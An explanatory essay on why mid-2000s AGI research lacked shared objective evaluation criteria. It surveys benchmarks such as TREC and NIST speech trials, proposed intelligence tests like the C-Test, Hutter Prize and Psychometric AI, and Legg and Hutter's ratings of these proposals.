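# Why research on artificial general intelligence had so few objective evaluation criteria in the mid-2000s

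## AGI research in the mid-2000s and how AI work was then judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, whereas an ordinary AI program handles only the task it was built for. In the 2000s the term also referred to a research community, at first a few dozen people, who wanted to build such a machine outright and thought most of AI had given up on it. Between about 2004 and 2010, several of them complained that they had no shared, objective way to tell a better theory or system from a worse one. Researchers elsewhere in AI had by then become quite strict about scoring their work, so general practice in the field does not by itself explain why AGI research lacked such a standard.

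### How AI split into specialties

The founders of AI in the 1950s set out to build thinking machines. One early attempt, the General Problem Solver, divided a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and some puzzles in which letters stand for digits. It could not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, attribute its narrow range to its rigidity. Expectations far exceeded results. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work had strong support from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave a group of students one summer to build a good part of a visual system. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, retell the story as an example of the period's optimism.

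By the 1970s the field had begun to break up. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman gave several reasons in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (Sloman, 2006). As their numbers grew, researchers kept finding deep sub-problems inside their problems. People who could barely keep up with their own area formed sub-communities with their own methods, conferences and journals. The failure of early predictions divided the field further, because researchers repeatedly blamed their tools and each new wave of tools produced another faction that knew little about the rest. In his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Ronald Brachman discussed the by then common view that AI had become "a loosely connected set of distinct specialty areas." In the printed version, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (Brachman, 2006), he worried that such a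 field has no place for studying how the parts of a mind work together.

AGI researchers call the product of this specialisation narrow AI: a system that does one task or works in one domain, such as chess, and must be redesigned to work outside it. Pennachin and Goertzel granted that some narrow programs were extremely successful. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on AGI theory, quote a standard AI textbook that praised the change because researchers now built on existing theories and based their claims on theorems or hard experiments rather than intuition. This was a real gain, and it came with a move to smaller questions. Researchers can count a program's errors in transcribing speech, but it is harder to measure whether a program thinks.

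### A small community takes a new name

The name AGI began as a suggestion for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI." Goertzel expected that title to cause offence and asked friends for alternatives. He writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence." Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology. Springer published the book in 2006, though most of the chapters dated from 2002 and 2003.

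Its editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, acknowledged that most of the projects were at an early stage of engineering and that some existed only as designs. They wrote that none had been "terribly successful yet" as general intelligence. They also wrote that a good percentage of the contributors had to be significantly wrong, because the approaches contradicted one another, but they did not say how to determine which ones.

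The community met for the first time under its new name that same year, at a workshop run by Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute on May 20 and 21, 2006, in North Bethesda, Maryland. The speakers came from several universities and from IBM. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (2006), the blogger LaBlogga wrote that theory still seemed to dominate over action. The institute was more hopeful and described AI as ready to move from narrow problem-solving to "human level intelligence," in a statement reproduced in KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006).

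About 40 researchers attended the 2006 meeting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online overview that the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang has kept up to date. The first full conference followed in 2008. Of the 66 papers submitted, 49 were accepted, and more than 130 people attended (AGI-08, 2008). Attendance had tripled in two years, but the community was still small enough to fit into one lecture hall. A journal began in 2009.

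The projects inside it had little in common. When Wang gave a talk on the field in Shanghai in June 2007, he listed thirteen that were active, aimed at general intelligence and well documented. Four of them, as Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the outline of that talk, presents them, give an idea of the spread:

- Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed design of memory, learning and control mechanisms meant to support all of a system's thinking, and its builders wanted it to come as close as practicable to using everything it knows on every task it meets.
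- Cyc is a vast store of everyday knowledge, at least a million facts by its team's early estimate, which trained staff write out in a formal language so that a program can reason with it.
- AIXI is a mathematical definition of the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and no computer can run it, because the definition calls for calculations that no program can complete.
- NARS is a reasoning system that learns from its own experience and has to manage, always, with too little knowledge and too little computing time.

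Wang sorted the projects by the kind of goal each pursued, since "making computers similar to the human mind" meant something different in nearly every case. For example, one group was writing an encyclopedia for machines, while another was proving theorems about an agent that could not be run.

The workshop produced one attempt to compare designs. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis had suggested that his architecture, LIDA, might serve as a common framework for discussing everyone's designs. Goertzel turned the idea into a list of simple questions that anyone with an AGI design could answer. He, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich answered them, and the workshop's book, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), printed their answers unaltered. The exercise compared four researchers' descriptions of their designs, but not how well the designs worked.

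### One task, shared data, one score

Researchers on speech and text had spent the previous two decades learning to work very differently, after serious setbacks. In the 1960s John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked machine translation and speech recognition as engineering without an adequate scientific basis. Liberman writes in a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher Fred Jelinek that Pierce's interventions halted most American research in both areas. After years of broken promises, DARPA's staff also needed a way to judge whether the work they funded was making progress.

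The answer was what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Jelinek promoted the idea from the mid-1980s, and it spread through speech recognition and machine translation with DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data. Under this framework, a sponsor picks one concrete problem, publishes some of the data so that anyone can build a system, and scores every system on the data it kept back. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern machine-learning benchmarks to this arrangement and describe such a benchmark as a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule, and a public ranking.

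Text search offers a clear example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has run the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, since 1992. Each year, according to NIST's *Overview*, NIST sends out a set of documents and questions, and each group runs its own search system on them and returns a ranked list of the documents it judges most relevant. NIST pools the lists, checks the documents for correctness and scores each system, and then everyone meets to discuss the results. Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* reports that twenty-five groups took part in the first round. Harman's *Overview of the Second Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-2)* adds that such groups had never before compared results on the same data with the same methods, so even this well-defined problem had no common standard of comparison until 1992. NIST estimates that the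 systems' effectiveness roughly doubled in the first six years. *Overview of the TREC 2006* (Voorhees, 2006) reports 107 participating groups from 17 countries in November 2006, half a year after the AGI workshop.

The speech trials that NIST ran for DARPA's research programmes worked in much the same way, with a score that anyone can follow. To obtain the word error rate, testers compare a system's transcript with an accurate one. They add up the words the system got wrong (S), left out (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the accurate transcript (N):

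word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recognition system that gets six words in a hundred wrong, omits three and adds one has an error rate of 10 percent. In 1995 NIST tested the best available systems on a radio business programme, and the lowest error rate was 27 percent. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, a NIST account of the trials, reports that the lowest rate in the 1998 tests on broadcast news was 13.5 percent. The two tests used different recordings, so the halving of the error rate is only a rough measure of progress.

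Comparisons between systems tested in the same year were much more reliable. IBM's system came first in 1998, but a significance test showed that its lead over systems from a French laboratory and Cambridge University could easily have been due to chance. The scores also showed how much accuracy a faster system lost. The best unrestricted system took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to transcribe it. A rival that kept to ten times the length had an error rate of 16.1 percent, which many users would consider a good trade for the extra speed.

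When a task became too easy, programme managers set a harder one, as they had when they moved from newspaper text read aloud to live broadcasts. NIST kept running its trials throughout the years when the AGI community was forming.

By then, funders were also asking for scores. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language-processing research, senior academics remembered an earlier DARPA that gave out "patient money" without requiring deliverables. One of them summed up the agency under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics." That is one person's recollection, and the interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change had done good; one said that comparing results had brought people together. The practice of measuring results spread well beyond DARPA's own programmes. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*,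 cites figures showing that the share of papers with no evaluation at the main conference on AI and law fell from more than 60 percent in 1987 to 20 percent by 2011.

### The Turing test, the Loebner Prize and IQ

None of these trials claimed to measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo explains that most AI researchers work from Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Under that definition, researchers only need to check whether the machine does the task. He argues that this suits specialised systems, but that general systems should be evaluated on their abilities, including the ability to learn to do what they cannot yet do.

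For intelligence itself there were two yardsticks that everybody had heard of. Alan Turing proposed the first in 1950. In the usual version of the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine that pretends to be a person, and has to say which is which. Turing meant the game as an argument against people who thought machine intelligence impossible, Hernández-Orallo notes, and later readers turned it into an actual examination. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, put it into practice with conversational programs. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted the test as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a machine could be highly intelligent and still make a poor impression of a human being. (People, they observed, cannot pass for pocket calculators.)

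The other standard was the IQ test. Psychologists give people short problems, such as completing a sequence, and treat the total score as a sign of general mental ability. This practice is based on the general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor that the tests share. The "general" in AGI alludes to it. Even for humans, *g* was controversial. Many psychologists doubted that any IQ test captured general intelligence, and Howard Gardner argued for a set of separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones.

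### Tests, benchmarks, measures, criteria and validity

People who argue about evaluation often use "test," "benchmark," "measure of intelligence" and "evaluation criterion" interchangeably, but the terms differ. A test is any procedure that gives a system something to do and records how it does, such as Turing's game. A benchmark is a fixed set of one or more tasks, with a scoring rule, that many groups use to compare their systems, as they do at TREC. A measure of intelligence is a rule that assigns a number to a system's intelligence, whether or not anyone can calculate it in practice. An evaluation criterion, the broadest of the four, is a stated standard for calling one theory or system better than another. It need not involve a number or a running program. One example is "Prefer the theory that explains more with fewer assumptions."

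Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. Two examiners who mark the same written driving exam will agree on the score, and the score is a fair guide to whether the candidate knows the road signs. It is a poor guide to whether she can join a motorway in the rain, even though the marking is just as objective. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow their approach from educational testing, therefore attach validity to the conclusion somebody draws from a score and not to the test on its own.

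They also give sufficient conditions for the most modest conclusion, that a system will do about as well on new cases of the same kind. The builders must not have used the test data, and the test cases must be numerous, independent random draws from the population of interest. A speech trial can come close to meeting those conditions for news broadcasts. Concluding from the same score that a system recognises speech well in general requires an argument that newsreaders are a fair stand-in for other speakers. NIST did not rely on that argument, and the first round of its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, in 2002, included broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings.

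## What researchers said was missing, and what already existed

Speech researchers in the mid-2000s could look up the previous year's error rates and try to beat them. People who wanted to measure intelligence itself said they had no comparable measure, and that hardly anyone in AI was looking for one.

### The complaint and who made it

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, gave the fullest account of what was missing in December 2007. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that nobody had published a general survey of tests and definitions of machine intelligence, and that few researchers knew of any alternative to the Turing test and its variants. The AI community had largely ignored the few alternatives that people had proposed. They thought this was a serious mistake, because other sciences rely on settled definitions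 and methods of measurement to build theories and judge practical advances. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), published the same month, called the lack of a survey "quite remarkable" and noted that most textbooks said very little about intelligence beyond a mention of Turing.

*Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (Fievet, 2005), a French magazine article on the pair's work, had already quoted Legg as surprised that so few people had tried to define intelligence for machines. He said again in 2010 that little work had been done.

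That year José Hernández-Orallo, in Valencia, and David Dowe, at Monash University in Australia, argued in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that AI researchers had preferred building intelligent systems to evaluating them, so nobody could say precisely how far AI had come since the 1950s. Researchers asked when a machine would pass a test such as Turing's, but seldom how well current machines scored. At best they held contests, but nobody could compare the results of even two consecutive editions of the same contest.

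By their account, an assessment needs an examinee, a set of tasks, and a procedure for running the tasks and turning the results into scores. AI researchers had focused mostly on the examinee and the tasks. For example, one work on cognitive architectures listed eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and derived twelve architectural requirements from them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe observe that none of the existing approaches to measuring intelligence followed those characteristics.

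All four critics were proposing remedies of their own, which gave them a reason to describe the gap as wide, though they may still have been right. Legg and Hutter's survey ends with universal intelligence, their formal measure of how well an agent does across all computable environments, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's paper introduces a new test.

Other leading figures in AGI research gave the matter less prominence. Wang and Goertzel opened the book of the 2006 workshop with replies to common objections against AGI research. Wang lists eight of them in his online overview:

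- AGI is impossible.
- There is no such thing as general intelligence.
- Special-purpose systems work better.
- Existing AI already includes AGI.
- It is too early to start.
- AGI is hype.
- The research is not fruitful.
- AGI is dangerous.

None of the eight is that researchers lack a way to measure progress, though "not fruitful" comes closest. Wang also left evaluation out of the four basic questions in his Shanghai talk of June 2007: what AI is, whether it is possible, how best to achieve it, and whether anyone should. His classification of the projects had no column for results. *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (Wang, 2010) later surveyed the approaches that AGI researchers used and recommended combining two: comparing a system's performance with human intelligence, and analysing what its underlying model assumes and implies. In 2007, then, the complaint that researchers lacked a way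 to measure progress came mainly from people working on formal measures, and it was about AI as a whole.

It also conflates three claims: that few people had proposed tests of machine intelligence, that researchers had not adopted the tests available, and that the field had no common test. These claims are distinct, because a field may have many tests that nobody uses, or several well-used tests that are each confined to one laboratory.

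### Letter puzzles with a calculated difficulty

The C-Test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, resembles an IQ test. The examinee sees a row of letters and supplies a missing one. In one item that Legg and Hutter reproduce, the row is a, d, g, j and the answer is m, because each letter comes three places after the one before. In a harder item, the row is a, a, z, c, y, e, x and the answer is g. This row alternates between two sequences, one going backwards through the alphabet a letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards two at a time (a, c, e, g).

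The easier item has a difficulty of 9 and the harder one a difficulty of 12. The C-Test's designers calculated these values from the questions themselves, whereas psychologists usually measure a question's difficulty by testing it on people. The natural starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. A row of letters that follows a simple rule has a short program, but a random row needs a program that lists every letter. No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the sequence.

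The C-Test therefore uses a variant by Leonid Levin that also charges a program for its running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p in bits + log₂(number of steps p takes)], over all programs p that print x

Under this rule, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, and so does a 25-bit program that takes 32 steps. Counting time makes the search finite. Once someone has found a program that scores 30, any program with a lower score must be shorter than 30 bits and finish in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, and a computer can in principle try every program within those limits.

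The designers also made sure that each item has one explanation much simpler than the alternatives, because otherwise a clever examinee could defend almost any answer. This means that marking needs no judgement, and that the choice of programming language, which affects the length of every program, matters less.

The trials of the C-Test that Legg and Hutter cite were on people, and they call the results intuitively reasonable. They knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had yet produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that the C-Test is passive. The examinee studies a sequence and answers, and nothing she does affects what comes next, whereas success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator." The C-Test could in principle place people and machines on one scale, but AGI researchers did not adopt it to compare their systems.

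In an unpublished 2006 report, Warren D. Smith proposed another test that relied on the theory of computation. An algorithm generates a problem, the agent answers, and the algorithm scores the answer. The agent can retry any number of times. When it requests the next problem, the score of its last attempt is added to a running total. Each exchange takes one unit of time, so retrying one problem leaves less time for the others. Smith defined the agent's intelligence as its running total as a function of time.

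Smith's test allowed only problems in the class P, which are roughly those a computer can solve without the running time becoming impractical as the problem grows. Legg and Hutter saw no reason to build that practical limit into a definition of intelligence, since an agent that could also solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. Smith also did not supply the problems, which was a larger obstacle to using the test. He suggested that researchers invent them and contribute them to a common pool, so the test could not be run until somebody did.

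### Compressing text

In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression. The idea resembles an exercise from the classroom, the cloze test, in which a teacher removes words from a passage and a pupil guesses them. The better the pupil understands the passage, the more words she gets right. A compression program can work in a similar way on every character of a text. It predicts the next character, and the more probable it thought the character that actually comes, the fewer bits it needs to record it:

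bits needed for a character = log₂(1 / probability the program gave it)

A character that the program thought had a one-in-two chance costs one bit, and a character with a one-in-eight chance costs three.

Programs that only count how often each letter occurs compress poorly. Better programs also model some grammar, and according to Legg and Hutter, the best ones of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People can also use general knowledge and follow an argument, and they need only about 1 bit. A figure of 1.5 bits corresponds to giving the right character a probability of about 35 percent on geometric average, and 1 bit corresponds to 50 percent. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much a program's model of language and the world still lacks.

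Legg and Hutter argue that a program that could compress a huge collection of human dialogue extremely well could also pass the Turing test. A machine fails the test when it produces a sentence that a person would be unlikely to produce. To compress dialogue that well, a program would have to know which sentences were likely at each point in a conversation, and it could then converse by choosing likely ones. Compression can also be used to compare programs that are nowhere near passing, because it gives each one a numerical score instead of only a pass or a fail.

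In 2006 Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, which he regarded as a reasonable sample of human knowledge. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so a contestant gains nothing by hiding the text inside it. The contest had a fixed task, a scoring rule and open entry, so it met every part of the definition of a benchmark except use by many AGI groups.

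AGI groups had little reason to enter the contest. Contestants have to submit a compression program, and none of the thirteen projects on Wang's 2007 list was a compression program. To enter, the makers of Soar or NARS would have had to turn a reasoning system into a specialised text predictor. Legg and Hutter conceded that a powerful compressor might not translate easily into a general-purpose AI.

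### Tests made for people

Bringsjord and Schimanski suggested in 2003 that AI researchers use the tests psychologists already had. Under their approach, Psychometric AI, a machine has to do very well on every recognised and validated intelligence test for people before it counts as intelligent, and doing so is enough. Bringsjord and Schimanski later included tests of artistic and literary creativity and of mechanical ability as well.

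Their group set out to build robots that could take such tests. One was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes arithmetic, vocabulary and short-term memory, as well as nonverbal tasks such as completing pictures and assembling objects. Another was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the examinee sees a short series of shapes, for instance a circle containing first a cross and then a triangle, and chooses the picture that best continues it.

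Psychologists had been refining tests of this kind since 1905, when Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. Psychometric AI therefore started with many working tests and a century of data on how people do on them. But Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, note that Wang and Goertzel, organisers of the AGI community, quickly dismissed any connection between AGI research and the psychologists' concept of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter doubted the tests for a more practical reason. A computer might do well using only a collection of programs written for IQ questions, and researchers who went beyond the standard tests to rule this out would again have to decide what to include.

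Three projects took children or animals as their standard:

- At the company Artificial Intelligence NV, the HAL project proposed measuring a program's conversation as specialists measure a child's, by its vocabulary, the length and grammar of its utterances and the kinds of response it gives. The result would be an age, which says more about an immature program than "failed the Turing test."
- IBM's Joshua Blue project measured its system on a range of language, social, association and learning tests, with the eventual aim of passing as a toddler. It had not fully specified that final test.
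- The company Adaptive AI tested its a2i2 system on a broad set of cognitive tasks and aimed for the level of a small mammal, on the grounds that even a small mammal has many of the abilities human-level intelligence requires, working together.

Adaptive AI had not published the tests it used, although Peter Voss described the a2i2 approach in a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the field its name. So at least one AGI group was using tests, but other groups could not run them or check the results.

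### Games and jobs

In 2002, Masum, Christensen and Oppacher proposed the Turing Ratio, which was based on performance instead of mental abilities. They defined intelligence empirically, as doing well at a broad range of tasks. A suitable task had to measure an important ability, allow several kinds of strategy, be reproducible, and stay relevant for a long time. Systems would compete in pairs and earn ratings, much as chess players do. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. Such a scale has no upper limit, and it can compare systems that have never competed with each other if they have opponents in common.

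The proposal did not specify which tasks to use or how to quantify the breadth, importance and relevance of each, and described this as an open challenge. Legg and Hutter considered these among the central problems of constructing any intelligence test and judged the approach incomplete.

In 2005 the Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a more familiar set of tasks, the jobs that people do for pay. His "employment test" would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Employers already judge whether somebody does a job acceptably, so the standard does not depend on any theory of the mind. But the test was a goal more than a procedure, and nobody could quickly score a 2005 research prototype on it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) later adopted it as a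 pragmatic goal for measuring progress.

Paul Cohen, another established AI researcher, compared several challenge problems, beginning with Turing's, in a 2005 essay titled "If Not Turing's Test, Then What?" He wanted to find out what makes a challenge good for science. He concluded that good challenges encourage researchers to let a system develop its abilities over time instead of dividing intelligence into separate problems. He thought this strategy was promising but largely untried. Nilsson and Cohen both published in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main American AI association, so mainstream researchers were also looking for a successor to the Turing test.

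### The NIST workshops

The best evidence against the complaint is a series of workshops called Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems. NIST, which also ran the text-search and speech trials, began holding them in 2000 in Gaithersburg, Maryland, a short drive from where the AGI researchers met in 2006.

The organisers' aim was close to what Legg and Hutter later called for. Alex Meystel, who moderated the advisers' correspondence before the first workshop, wanted standard measures that would show a system's level of intelligence "separately from its present concrete application." *The Preliminary Discussions* (Meystel, 2000), which reproduces the letters, shows that he had a commercial reason. Software for searching documents, finding patterns in data and understanding speech contains similar parts, such as ones that group information or recognise an expected pattern. If engineers knew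 how good each part was in itself, they could reuse the good ones and save a great deal of money. Meystel admired the results of TREC, the text-search trials, but he could not tell from them whether a search system's components would be useful in an autonomous vehicle.

Some of his advisers doubted that anyone could measure intelligence apart from a task. John Cherniavsky of the US National Science Foundation wrote that he liked "limited tests such as TREC or the DARPA speech understanding" because he found the questions difficult and controversial. Kanayama, a roboticist, wanted to define a problem first. He wrote that a team of unmanned vehicles that was good at playing soccer might be bad at clearing a minefield or chasing an escaped prisoner. Meystel replied that about forty years earlier, engineers had designed the controls of each metal-cutting machine individually, until they realised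 that one standard kind of controller could run them all. He expected a similar development in intelligent systems.

A suggestion from Larry Reeker of NIST shows what measurement looked like in practice. He pointed the board to three ways of judging a program that plays backgammon:

- The program can play thousands of games against a standard opponent program. This gives accurate statistics, but they are hard to translate into human terms.
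- It can play human masters, who can also comment on its moves. They play slowly, so there are usually only a few dozen games, and their comments are partly subjective.
- Researchers can simulate how the program's decisions turn out.

Reeker thought the methods had wider uses, and Meystel believed they could work for most intelligent systems with some autonomy. Each method still requires a particular task with winners and losers, though Meystel had hoped to avoid relying on particular tasks.

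The series attracted people interested in general intelligence. John Laird, one of the main developers of Soar, was among the advisers who wrote to Meystel. Hernández-Orallo presented work on measuring factors of intelligence at the 2000 workshop, the HAL group presented its child-language proposal the same year, and IBM's Joshua Blue team followed in 2002. Legg and Hutter cite all three papers in their survey and describe the individual tests, but they do not discuss the workshops as a place where researchers were already trying to agree on measures.

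None of these participants explained why AGI researchers made so little use of the workshops, but a likely reason is what the later ones covered. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the workshops the most prominent engineering effort on measurement, but note that they typically dealt with very limited or specialised scenarios, systems or applications. The advisers could not agree on what intelligence was, and the robot builders who took part had particular machines to evaluate. A workshop on measuring how well a vehicle navigates would have had little to offer someone building a reasoning system or the inventor of AIXI.

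Engineers, especially those working on fuzzy systems (control programs that reason with degrees of truth), also used the term "machine intelligence quotient." Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that writers used it in different ways and without a precise definition. They also rejected the name, because a person's IQ is a position within a population of similar people, and machines do not form such a population.

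### How much of the complaint holds

Legg and Hutter's own survey disproves the claim that few people had proposed tests. Its closing comparison has eleven entries, only four of which are versions of the Turing test, and it leaves out Nilsson's proposal. Finished tests, however, were scarce. The Turing Ratio had no tasks, Smith's test had no problems to solve, the toddler test lacked a full specification, and Adaptive AI kept its tests private. In 2007 an outsider with a working system could have tried the C-Test, a compression contest, a standard IQ test or the Loebner Prize, and not much else.

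Legg and Hutter's claim that the community had ignored the proposals is better supported. The people who used a test were usually the ones who had proposed it. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado tried out the C-Test, Bringsjord's group built robots for Psychometric AI, and IBM and Adaptive AI each measured its own system by its own standard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, after discussing the Turing test, wrote that nobody had put any of the many lesser-known proposals into practice. That is slightly too strong, given the Hutter Prize and the work at IBM, but there are few such exceptions.

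The claim that the field had no common test holds up best. The Loebner Prize was open to everyone and offered $100,000 for a program that could pass as human, but researchers in the field did not accept it as a measure of their work. Legg and Hutter report that almost no AI research was specifically directed at passing the Turing test, and that the most successful Loebner entrants concentrated on faking human fallibility. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read, were much more widely used, but website owners wanted them to keep programs out, and their designers had to change them whenever programs learned to read them.

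No common test emerged soon afterwards. In 2012 the organisers of a symposium on replacing Turing's test wrote that AI had many test beds and specific benchmarks but no agreement on "what a general test should even look like." *Revisiting Turing and His Test* (Müller and Ayesh, 2012) also gave a reason agreement was hard to reach. A generally intelligent system should cope with surroundings that its designers could not fully predict, but the more complex and changeable the surroundings are, the harder it is to give every system the same test.

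## What an objective criterion would have to be

Speech researchers could call their error rates objective in a simple sense, because anyone who counted the mistakes in the same transcript got the same number. People who wanted an objective test of intelligence usually wanted more than consistent scoring, but they differed on what else the test should provide.

### Four senses of "objective"

When researchers asked for an objective test, they could mean any of the following:

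- The result does not depend on who judges.
- The test is theory-neutral, meaning that researchers with different theories of intelligence would all accept its result as evidence.
- The test does not favour humans over machines or animals.
- The research community accepts the test and uses it.

A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. The result of a Turing test, for example, depends heavily on the judges. Legg and Hutter report that judges have mistaken plainly unintelligent programs for people and at least one person for a machine, because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare." The test also favours humans, since a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors. The test is closer to being theory-neutral, because Turing designed it to avoid defining intelligence, so a program of any design can enter.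 Even so, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that passing would not establish intelligence, because a machine might in principle pass by using an enormous table of stored answers.

A written IQ test with an answer key mostly removes the influence of the judge, but without an examiner present, nobody may notice that a candidate has poor eyesight or barely speaks the language. The choice of questions still depends on a theory of intelligence. David Wechsler thought that Binet's tests relied too much on verbal skill, which put deaf people at a disadvantage, so he added nonverbal problems. Louis Thurstone divided intelligence into seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford into 120 categories, so tests based on their two schemes would contain different questions. IQ tests are also made for human minds, but some of their tasks favour computers. Binet asked children to remember digits,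 which any computer can do perfectly. Whether a test is accepted also depends on the community. Most psychologists accept that IQ tests measure something important, but few AGI researchers adopted them.

Some researchers have given up theory neutrality on purpose. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. This gives the definition a strong empirical basis, but only for humans, so a machine would get no credit for an ability that people do not have.

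A compression score is the size of a file, so everyone who measures the file gets the same number. But people wrote the text for adults, and Legg and Hutter point out that a young child knows a good deal about how to act in the world, little of which would help in compressing an encyclopedia. The score is also evidence of intelligence only for those who believe that predicting text well requires understanding it. A researcher who thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to act sensibly under time pressure could accept that the score is accurate without treating it as evidence of intelligence.

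### Legg and Hutter's ratings

Legg and Hutter started from what psychologists expect of an intelligence test for people. A person who takes it twice should get about the same score, the examiner should have little influence on the result, and the test should be cheap enough for an army to give to all its recruits. The score should also predict something outside the test, such as later success at school. This last requirement is hard to apply to other species or to programs, which have no school careers to predict. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, and it is not clear what a test of their intelligence ought to predict. Legg and Hutter remark that if it were the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

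They then listed twelve properties that a test or definition of machine intelligence should have, and rated eleven proposals on each. The table shows their ratings for five of the eleven.

| Property | What it requires | Turing test | Text compression | Psychometric AI | C-Test | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Captures intelligence, not a part of it or something related | debatable | debatable | yes | debatable | yes |
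| Informative | Gives a number, or several, for comparing agents | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wide range | Covers very low to superhuman intelligence | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| General | Applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm | no | debatable | yes | debatable | yes |
| Dynamic | Directly tests learning over time | debatable | no | unknown | no | yes |
| Unbiased | Favours no culture or species | no | debatable | debatable | yes | yes |
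| Fundamental | Need not change as technology changes | no | debatable | no | yes | yes |
| Formal | Has a precise, ideally mathematical, specification | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Objective | Makes no use of judges' opinions | no | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Fully defined | Leaves nothing to specify later | debatable | yes | debatable | yes | yes |
| Universal | Does not centre on humans | no | debatable | no | yes | yes |
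| Practical | Runs quickly and automatically | debatable | yes | debatable | yes | no |

"Objective" is only one of the twelve properties, and Legg and Hutter use it narrowly to mean that the test doesn't rely on judges. "Unbiased" and "universal" cover fairness to non-humans. None of the properties requires that researchers with rival theories accept the result, or that anyone use the test.

Legg and Hutter gave the Turing test no "yes" ratings and universal intelligence eleven. They were rating their own measure by properties they had chosen, and acknowledged that some of the scores were debatable. Universal intelligence is the only one of the eleven proposals with a clear "yes" for "dynamic," a property they had argued for earlier in the paper. At least one of their other ratings needs a qualification, because Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*,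 showed that the measure is unbiased only if its users restrict the choice of reference machine, the universal computer on which they measure program length.

Even with those reservations, Legg and Hutter's ratings support the complaint that something was missing. Of the eleven proposals, they gave a clear "yes" for validity only to Psychometric AI and universal intelligence, and a clear "yes" for practicality only to text compression and the C-Test. They therefore rated no proposal as both clearly valid and clearly practical.

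### Rohrer's seven characteristics

Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, wanted something that AGI groups could start using soon. In 2010, Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, listed seven characteristics:

- **Fitness.** Success on the benchmark should solve the right problem. A company that judges itself only by its number of reported injuries can get a perfect score if nobody does any work.
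- **Breadth.** Success should require a broad problem-solving ability. Human-level play at chess had not led to human-level performance elsewhere.
- **Specificity.** The benchmark should give a quantity, so that researchers can compare systems that are all far from the goal. Rohrer suggested calibrating scores against people of different ages, or even against other species.
- **Low cost.** Running it should not take too much time, money or power.
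- **Simplicity.** Someone with only a high school diploma should be able to understand it, which would help with funders and journalists.
- **Range.** It should give meaningful results for both primitive and very advanced systems.
- **Task focus.** It should reward what a system does, whatever methods its builders prefer.

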